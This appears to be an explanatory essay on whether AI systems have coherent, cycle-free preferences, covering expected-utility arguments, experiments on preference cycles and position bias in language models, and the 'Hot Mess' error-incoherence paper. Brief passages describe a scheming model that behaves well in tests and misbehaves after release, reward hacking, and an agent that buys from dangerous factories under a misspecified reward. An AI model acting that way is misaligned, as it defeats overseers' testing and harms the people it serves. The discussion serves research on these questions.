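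Nobody knows how strong these pressures are in general. Grace notes that people still violate the independence axiom in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly learned other things that evolution took a very long time to produce. Researchers can measure whether preference cycles become rarer as language models become more capable.

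### Why capable agents might stay incoherent

Bales doubts that advanced AI will eliminate every exploitable pattern in its preferences. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, like the agent that compared delivery plans by counting criteria. Yet many boards vote this way despite strong commercial competition, so either the cycles do little harm in practice or voting has advantages that make up for them.

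The benefits of coherence may also be smaller than they look. A cycle in an AI system's preferences may do it little harm unless someone is able and willing to exploit it. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose money to a fraudster, or to an investor who knows more about the stock market. Developers who want to protect an AI from exploitation might do better to teach it about finance than to look for cycles.

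Removing incoherence also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation if an agent describes the world in fine detail, so the agent would have to approximate or leave things out. Bales also describes an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To break the cycle, it might design the successor to prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, and the original AI would regard this as paying for something worse.

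*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues, with low confidence, that capable systems won't have a single goal that never changes. On this view, people and other animals have values that influence them in particular situations, and AI systems trained by reinforcement are likely to develop values in a similar way. A reply to the post suggests that such agents could remove the conflicts they notice among their values without becoming maximisers of one utility function. For example, the purchasing agent could settle on a ranking of its three box suppliers without deciding how to compare every possible order of boxes and tape.

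Bales makes a weaker prediction, that optimisation will make AI systems more like expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they are likely to meet. Grace's view is similar. The evidence in this debate supports a tendency of unknown strength much better than the claim that every highly capable agent will have one utility function.

### Coherence, goals and danger

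A coherent AI system may not pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and one that does may not be dangerous. The twitching robot is coherent in the weak sense that some utility function fits its behaviour, but it has no apparent goal. A chess program clearly tries to win, but it poses little threat if all it can do is choose moves.

An agent doesn't have to be coherent to pursue goals. Most people have some inconsistent preferences and still finish university or raise children. The purchasing agent gets boxes delivered even though it can't rank its suppliers. A system can also be dangerous without being coherent or having goals. For example, a large industrial robot that moved at random could injure an operator standing next to it.

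Shah argues that several familiar worries about AI are really about goals. For example, Omohundro argued that AI systems would turn their aims into utility functions and then protect those functions from change, but he assumed that an AI system has goals that it acts to achieve. Another worry is that a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe, but that depends on the mistake. A function that gives the highest score to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe would do little harm. The danger is greater if the function is wrong about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences being real.

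Shah accepts that utility functions and goals can be connected. If a system contains an explicit utility function and works out how to maximise it, the function must be fairly simple, and simple functions are more likely to produce behaviour we would call pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Grace's argument suggests one such connection. An agent that already has goals will usually pursue them more effectively if its preferences stop working against each other.

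None of this shows that an intelligent system must have goals, which is the step Shah disputes. Shah agrees that nobody would choose to build a highly intelligent robot that only twitched, but this is a fact about what people want from AI. A company that pays for a purchasing agent wants it to get boxes and will replace it if it doesn't. How dangerous the agent could be depends on what else it would do to get boxes and on what the company lets it control.

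## Tests for preference cycles in language models

A company can look for a preference cycle in its purchasing agent by offering it pairs of suppliers and recording its picks. Researchers test language models in much the same way. They list options, such as gambles, portfolios or moral wrongs, and put two in a prompt, labelled A and B. The model has to answer with one letter. The researchers test every pair, usually many times and in both orders, then count how many groups of three options form a cycle.

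Researchers need to compare the share of groups that contain a cycle with a baseline, the share that random choices would produce. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles, so a model that chose at random from each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups. Some researchers score a group only when the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then check whether the third answer fits. Random choices would fail that check half the time, so the baseline for this method is 50%.

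### Noise can look like a cycle

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an agent ranks three suppliers A, B, C but follows this ranking in only 80% of its answers. If a tester asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. If the tester asks about each pair a hundred times and takes the majority answer for each, those answers will almost never form a cycle. So a tester can't tell from a single round of questions whether an agent has cyclic preferences or has a ranking that it follows inconsistently.

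With some models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of repeating the question. Either way, they get a share of choices for each pair and must decide which sets of shares count as transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) uses two standards. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture model requires that some mixture of rankings could have produced the shares. For three options, this means that the shares around a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to no more than 2, the same limit as in the example of the student's adviser and the three meeting places.

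| A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority cycle? | Could a mixture of rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | No | No |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Yes | No |

Only the last row is strong evidence of a cycle. In the 60% row, the model might be following a different ranking each time. The row with two 100% entries has no majority cycle, but it fails the mixture test. A model that always picks A over B and B over C would also always pick A over C if it followed some ranking each time. A model can therefore score low on the mixture test because one of its choices varies between trials, even if the others are consistent.

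### How position bias creates cycles and hides them

Many language models favour the option listed first in the prompt, or the one listed second. Suppose an agent always picks the first supplier listed. If the prompts list A before B, B before C, and C before A, its answers form a cycle. If the prompts use alphabetical order, the same agent picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent ranking. Neither result depends on the suppliers themselves. If the order is randomised for each pair, the agent's answers look random.

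The bias can be very large. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between identical portfolios without writing out any reasoning. They scored each model from 0 (all its probability on one label) to 1 (an even split). Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1.

To remove the bias, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and compared the log-odds of the two labels. If $\Delta u$ is the log-odds in favour of the first label and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the same quantity after the options swap places, the corrected preference is

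$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right].$$

For example, suppose being listed first adds 3 to the log-odds that the model chooses a supplier, and the model prefers supplier A to supplier B by 1. The log-odds of choosing the first-listed supplier are then 3 + 1 = 4 when A is first and 3 − 1 = 2 when B is first. Half the difference is 1, which is the model's preference for A.

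Correcting for listing order is a good way to measure the model's leaning, but the model would nearly always have picked whichever supplier was listed first. A company's purchases would depend on which email the agent read first, even though the corrected preferences were coherent.

### Gambles, portfolios and budgets

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles, three of them from Tversky's experiments on people who ignore small differences. They wrote each question in six formats, for example with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and collected 60,000 choices. They then ran 600 statistical comparisons, each comparing one of the two standards with a model that allowed any pattern of choices. Only 11 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those concerned the mixture model. Seven of the 11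 came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from questions that gave the chance as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize, so the format made some difference.

All 11 failures came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions. The base versions, which had only learned to predict text, never failed, but this may not mean that they had better preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a language model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen each gamble exactly half the time. That result fits the mixture model perfectly, so the test can't distinguish an agent with many rankings from one that ignores the gambles.

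In Buchanan and Foster's main test, each portfolo had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. After correcting for position, they measured how often choices were transitive in groups of three portfolios where the first two choices formed a chain (A over B, and B over C). Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were transitive every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 0.857, so about one in seven of its scored groups formed a cycle. Random choices would have scored 0.5.

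The models probably did well because the options were simple. All the models were averse to risk, and most of their choices fit a formula that values each portfolio by its return and risk alone. As with the delivery plans, an agent that scores each option separately and takes the higher score can't form a cycle. The models were less consistent when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Adding it changed how often the models chose one of the original two over the other, considerably in some models. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might change its choice between two good suppliers after receiving a much worse offer from a third.

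Language models have also scored high on budget tests. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people score in similar experiments. But the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were fewer chances for choices to conflict. Andrews also cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made its purchases substantially less coherent.

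### Moral values

Moral wrongs, unlike portfolios, don't have numbers that a model can combine. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from most to least severe, and presented each group in two orders. Across the five models, this produced 60 sets of 21 choices. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning.

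In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin flips would do this in about one set in 416, so the models were far from random. But the rankings were usually weak. Models gave at least 90% probability to every choice their ranking required in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets passed the mixture test. Some failures may be slight, because the researchers used exact probabilities with no margin for near-ties. A set fails the majority test if three choices form a loop, even at 51% each.

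The effect of presentation order is more worrying. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two descriptions in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's groups, physical harm went from the most serious kind of wrong to the second least serious. A ranking that nearly reverses when the descriptions are swapped is a poor guide to what a model would do next, although order can also affect people's moral judgements.

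Averaging hid these problems. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the six groups and both orders, and four of the five models then had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. The averages also passed the mixture test, although Gemini had failed it on all twelve of its separate sets. This can happen if, for example, a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always makes the opposite choices in another. The average is then 50% for every pair, which an even mixture of any two opposite rankings would also produce. Testers should therefore look for cycles before averaging over situations.

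### Does coherence rise with scale?

The claim that larger models have more coherent preferences comes mainly from *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They asked language models to choose between described outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They reported that the models' preferences were largely transitive and fitted a utility function, and that preferences became stronger and more coherent as models grew larger and more capable.

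These choices were hypothetical, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies on choices they had to carry out. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, mostly from the website Quora, picked the one it preferred to answer, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and began work on it.

On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general index of capability and its probability of forming a cycle was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was also negative for six other measures of capability.

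Position bias explains part of this. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first option were 257 to 1 when the two tasks were otherwise equally attractive. Wang and colleagues counted cycles without correcting for position. When they left out the most biased models, the correlation on Quora questions weakened slightly to −0.60. On GDPval it weakened to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 13 models.

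Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave when options appear in a random order. The corrected figures are more useful for judging whether capable models have better-organised preferences, but they leave the answer uncertain for professional tasks.

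Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no clear benefit from scale. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, the versions might range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They compared each version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. A model should pick a better generator over a bicycle at least as often as it picks a worse generator over the bicycle. If it picks the excellent generator over the good one, the good generator over the bicycle, and the bicycle over the excellent generator, its preferences form a cycle.

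Each model produced 3,000 series of seven win rates, one series for each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated outcome. The researchers' main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of series in which the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
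| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. But reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. Even without reasoning, the full GPT-5.4 picked the better of two steps 99% of the time when shown both together.

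A whole series fails if the win rate drops at any step, even from 10 out of 20 to 9 out of 20. A difference of one answer is weak evidence of a cycle, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that the other 58.7% of series contain cycles. The models' win rates mostly rose, and the closest series that never falls accounted for about 93% of their variation on average.

The measure can also produce scores that are too high. A completely flat series passes, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100%, because every step would win half its trials. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were also notably flat. Its score may be high partly because its choices depended little on how good the generator was.

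### Why the findings disagree

Wang and colleagues counted cycles among fixed options, while Ajayi and colleagues checked whether small improvements ever lowered a win rate. A model with firm preferences between questions about cooking, coding and relationships could have very few cycles among them and still respond unevenly to seven slightly different generators.

The two groups also meant different things by scale. Wang and colleagues compared models of widely varying ability, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ajayi and colleagues relied mainly on three sizes of one recent model. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), so a small model may behave much like a larger one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this.

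Part of the apparent effect of capability could also come from reasoning. The six least capable models in Wang and colleagues' list answered without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could choose to. On average, the models that could reason had much less position bias. Ajayi and colleagues varied reasoning separately.

The choice of options also affects the results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 0.994 for transitivity on Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, higher than the more capable Claude 4.5 Haiku. When nearly every model does well, larger ones have little room to improve.

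More capable models seem to have fewer preference cycles in studies that compare models across a wide range of ability and use varied questions. The evidence doesn't show that making a particular model larger will make its preferences coherent, or that the most capable models have no cycles.

### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models of any size can't avoid intransitive preferences because of how they produce text. A model uses the prompt to assign probabilities to possible next words, then either gives the most likely word or picks one at random according to those probabilities.

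The argument assumes that an ideal model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they reflect one underlying view of what the words say. For example, if the model gives "yes" a 40% chance when asked whether a statement is true, it should give "no" a 40% chance when asked whether the statement is false. For questions about preferences, Goldstein takes this to mean that all the answers reflect one set of probabilities over rankings. Suppose those probabilities are as follows.

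| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

Rankings that put A before B have a total probability of 40% + 20% = 60%. The total is also 60% for B before C and for C before A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Condorcet found the same pattern in voting, with voters instead of possible rankings.

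The example works, but it doesn't establish Goldstein's stronger conclusion that a model must have some cycle if it spreads its probability over enough rankings. Suppose the model gives 30% to the ranking A, B, C, 20% each to A, C, B and B, A, C, and 10% to each of the other three. All six rankings then have some probability, but the model picks A over B with probability 60%, B over C with 60% and A over C with 70%, so its most likely answers form the ranking A, B, C.

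Buchanan and Foster's mathematics suggests the more general reply that next-word prediction doesn't require a model's preferences to form cycles. They show that the usual rule for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and choosing the highest total. If each supplier had the same score in every prompt, the higher-scoring of any two would always be the more likely answer, so the most likely answers couldn't form a cycle, although every ranking would have some probability. Cycles can arise if a supplier's score changes with its rival, its position or the wording of the question, and models often change their answers for such reasons.

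Goldstein also goes too far in adding that any two possible rankings are enough to produce a cycle when a model answers at random according to its probabilities. If the only two rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, then C always loses, and no combination of answers can form a cycle. More varied rankings allow occasional cycles, like those of the agent that follows its ranking 80% of the time. These cycles could cost the model money if a trader repeated an offer until the model accepted it.

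The measurements don't fit the argument very well either. Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because training rewards them for predicting varied text. But GPT-5.2 was at least 90% certain of every choice in half of its sets of moral questions, and those choices formed a ranking. In 47 of the 60 sets across all five models, no mixture of rankings could explain the answers, so the answers lacked the kind of semantic coherence that Goldstein assumes. The argument therefore doesn't explain most of the inconsistency that Wasson and colleagues found, though these results don't refute it, because Goldstein is describing an ideal model.

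Goldstein also concedes that the argument applies only when each question starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, a model's earlier choices remain in its context, so after picking A over B and B over C, it can pick A over C to match. A purchasing agent that kept its past orders in context could stay coherent for a year, while another copy that happened to make different early choices settled on a different ranking. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI, but the AI could avoid them in a long enough conversation by keeping its choices consistent.

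### Exploiting cycles and training them away

Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that a trader can exploit a language model's intransitive preferences with a money pump, and its inconsistent probabilities with a set of bets that together guarantee the model a loss. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning. This reduction agrees with the GPT-5.4 results and suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

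Andrews proposes that, during training, a developer generate hypothetical decisions, collect the model's answers, and lower its reward in proportion to how badly the answers conflict. Andrews describes three penalties.

One concerns probabilities. If the model gives event $E_i$ probability $p(E_i)$, and $b_i$ is the size of a trader's bet on that event, the penalty is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

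$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\left(1_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\right), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the possible outcomes, and $1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if event $E_i$ happens and 0 otherwise. A negative $b_i$ means that the trader bets against the event. The agent that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance has a penalty of 0.10, because the trader can bet half a dollar against each and, whatever the weather, gain 30 cents on one bet and lose 20 cents on the other. The penalty would be zero if the two probabilities added up to 100%.

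Another penalty, for purchases, is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. For the packs of boxes and rolls of tape bought in March and April, the index was 0.8, so the penalty would be 0.2.

The third standard covers beliefs and preferences together. A model might state sensible probabilities and make sensible purchases but fail to use the probabilities when it buys. To test this, a developer would have it buy tickets that pay out in different circumstances and check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the purchases. For example, suppose that in March the model buys more tickets that pay if it rains and fewer that pay if it's sunny than it does in April. It meets the standard only if the price of rain tickets relative to sunshine tickets was no higher in March than in April.

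Some evidence suggests that training of this kind could work. Andrews cites several experiments in which further training made models' probabilities more coherent. In one, Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events, and contradictions between its forecasts became less common even though the reward didn't target them. This is a small example of the outside pressure towards coherence that Grace describes. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its later choices closely matched both targets.

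These penalties can't replace other training, since a model could avoid every cycle by always choosing the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet. Andrews also suggests testing coherence within one role at a time, since a model may have no reason to make the same choices when playing a cautious pensioner as when playing a young investor. Song and colleagues question whether developers should enforce transitivity at all, because doing so might make a system inflexible. For a purchasing agent that serves one company with stable needs, inflexibility seems a smaller risk than leaving a cycle in place.

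### From answers to actions

In most of these experiments, as in a survey, the model reads two short descriptions and answers with one letter, and its choice has no consequences. A purchasing agent reads long emails, looks up prices, keeps records and places an order. Its instructions also tell it the company's priorities, whereas Buchanan and Foster left the trade-off between return and risk open to see what models would do by default. A model that is inconsistent about imaginary generators might be consistent about boxes once it knows that price matters most. Or it might be less consistent, because real offers differ in more ways and the agent has more text to misread.

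What models say they prefer doesn't always predict what they do. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values models express and the actions they take. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments come closer to testing action, since each model had to answer the question or start the task it had picked. The models showed some consistent patterns, such as avoiding questions whose honest answer the asker would probably dislike. But the researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, and the models never faced lasting consequences for a bad choice. When the same models had free time, they mostly wrote similar reflective essays, but they did quite different things once they had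 a computer terminal and web access. Preferences that look alike in writing may therefore lead to different behaviour when a model has tools.

The tests are still useful for finding faults that could also appear in a working agent. If a model's choice between two similar suppliers changes when they swap places in a prompt, a company has good reason to check whether its agent favours the first email it opens. The company can run the complete agent on practice purchases, with the same instructions, tools and records it will have at work, and change only the order in which the offers arrive.

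## Inconsistent errors: a different property also called incoherence

An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A gives the same answer every time it is asked about the same pair, yet its preferences are incoherent. An agent that tosses a coin before each order to choose between two equally good suppliers varies its choices, but they don't contradict each other, because a ranking with the two suppliers tied fits every order.

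Some AI researchers use "incoherence" to mean that a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. They have reported that more capable models are sometimes more incoherent in this sense. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding about preference cycles.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The work began with a 2023 blog post in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly.

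To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five, including one who had helped make the list, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

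The instructions phrased the question about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by the other group.

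These are the opinions of eleven people, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that clever creatures might look incoherent only because people can't follow their plans.

Critics objected that the wording mixes two properties, how simple an entity's aims are and whether its parts work against each other. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so a rater can only judge whether a simple one does. The questions about a utility function and consistent goals therefore favour anything with a simple aim, such as a thermostat. The question about self-undermining behaviour concerns the second property. A large company might pursue hundreds of aims efficiently, while a person with one simple aim might keep making the same commitment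 and abandoning it.

Both properties differ from having preferences without cycles. A purchasing agent that gives fixed weights to fifty features of every offer has a complicated aim, but its decisions are coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal, but the survey gives little support for this even if the raters were right. As Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged, an agent's effectiveness depends roughly on its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8. If its capability rises to 100 and the share falls to 40%, its effectiveness still rises to 40.

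### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions to find how much of a model's error stays the same across attempts and how much changes.

Suppose the company needs 100 packs of boxes. One agent orders 90 packs every time. Another orders 90 or 110, with equal chances. Each is always off by 10, so each has an average squared error of 100. But the first agent's error is all bias, meaning the gap between its average order and the right one, while the second agent's is all variance, meaning the spread of its orders around their own average. In general,

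$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The first agent has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has 1. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Because this is a share, it can rise while a model gets better.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
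|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Newer model | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The newer model makes a fifth as much error as the older one, and its variance is slightly lower. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell much more than its variance.

The researchers adapted the formula to each kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between sets of probabilities. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the typical distance between that average and a single attempt. Two other error measures gave similar patterns.

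On programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests a model's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability $p$, the average error on that test is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals $p$. It is therefore 0.9 for a model that passes the test 90% of the time and 0.1 for one that passes it 10% of the time. Over many tests, a high error-incoherence means that most of the failures came on tests that the model passed on other attempts.

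### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these. The tests used science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

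Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the rise. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning.

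*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why mistakes vary more when models reason for longer. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's answers look plausible, while a long argument could make any of them look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them. A company can still expect its agent's mistakes to vary more on long attempts, but this explanation weakens the inference that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

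Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that happens to think for a long time about a question may be struggling with it, whereas a larger budget may give it more chances to catch its mistakes. These results therefore don't conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning made GPT-5.4's preferences more orderly, since they also compared settings instead of sorting attempts by length.

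Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the older model in the table, averaging ten attempts would cut variance from 0.01 to 0.001 and error-incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.02. A purchasing agent could draft ten recommendations and combine them before placing an order, since it can't average orders it has already placed.

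### Does error-incoherence rise with model size?

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where Hägele and colleagues describe the trend as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence on the general-knowledge questions did not rise with size, even in the hardest group. The length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

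A clearer increase came from an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

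The variance in this experiment measures how much the results differed between starting points. The models always gave their most likely prediction, so the same starting point would have led to the same finish. This variance is therefore not quite the same as an agent giving different answers to one question.

### The critics and the change of name

The strongest criticism came from RobertM in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The first version of the "Hot Mess" paper called its new measure "incoherence", and RobertM argued that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. Under the measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as highly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent, although it is rarely wrong, and RobertM saw no reason to rule out that such a model would pursue harmful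 goals.

RobertM also thought the paper emphasised its results on model size selectively. In most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than small ones, and sometimes less. With Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The smallest models in the artificial task missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence of whether a capable system would have the wrong aim.

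One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" for the measure, but still often calls models simply "incoherent".

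Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written in a hurry. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They had first written that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", and now write that larger models don't reliably make more coherent errors.

On size, Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence robustly increases with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, so the only measured increase of this kind is in the artificial task. RobertM's argument is stronger on this point. The paper supports the claim that larger models don't always have lower error-incoherence, but it gives little reason to expect error-incoherence to keep rising with size.

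Sohl-Dickstein also thought that we would be in a much better position with a model that had little error and almost no bias. When such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would at least differ between copies and over time. A model that secretly schemed would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its failures would show up as bias.

That is true if the scheming shows up in the test. A model that answers every test question properly and misbehaves only after its release would add no bias to the test results, and its few unintentional mistakes could all be variance. The measure covers only the errors that researchers have observed, so it misses any kind of error that a model has no occasion to make during the test.

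The measured bias also depends on the choice of target. If developers reward a purchasing agent for low prices when the company also cares about safety, the agent may learn to buy from dangerous factories every time. It then has no error relative to what the developers rewarded but a large bias relative to what the company wanted. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks contained no important mistake of this kind, but they expect such mistakes to dominate if training makes the other sources of error small enough. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

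### Error-incoherence and preferences

An agent can have either fault without the other.

| Agent | Do its answers vary? | Do its preferences form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A over B, B over C and C over A | No | Yes |
| Makes the same three choices 90% of the time | Yes | Yes |
| Always picks the most dangerous factory | No | No |
| Tosses a coin between equally good suppliers | Yes | No |

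An agent with a perfectly steady preference cycle has an error-incoherence of 0, the lowest possible value. Suppose the company ranks the suppliers A, B, C. The agent then chooses wrongly between C and A every time, so its error is all bias. The same is true for any other strict ranking, because at least one of the agent's three choices goes against it.

Reducing error-incoherence can also create a cycle. Suppose an agent switches between three rankings, like the adviser with the meeting places, and so chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If the company still ranks the suppliers A, B, C and scores each choice as right or wrong, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.5. If the company then asks about each pair a hundred times and follows the majority, the variance and the error-incoherence almost disappear, but the company is left with a firm preference for A over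 B, B over C and C over A.

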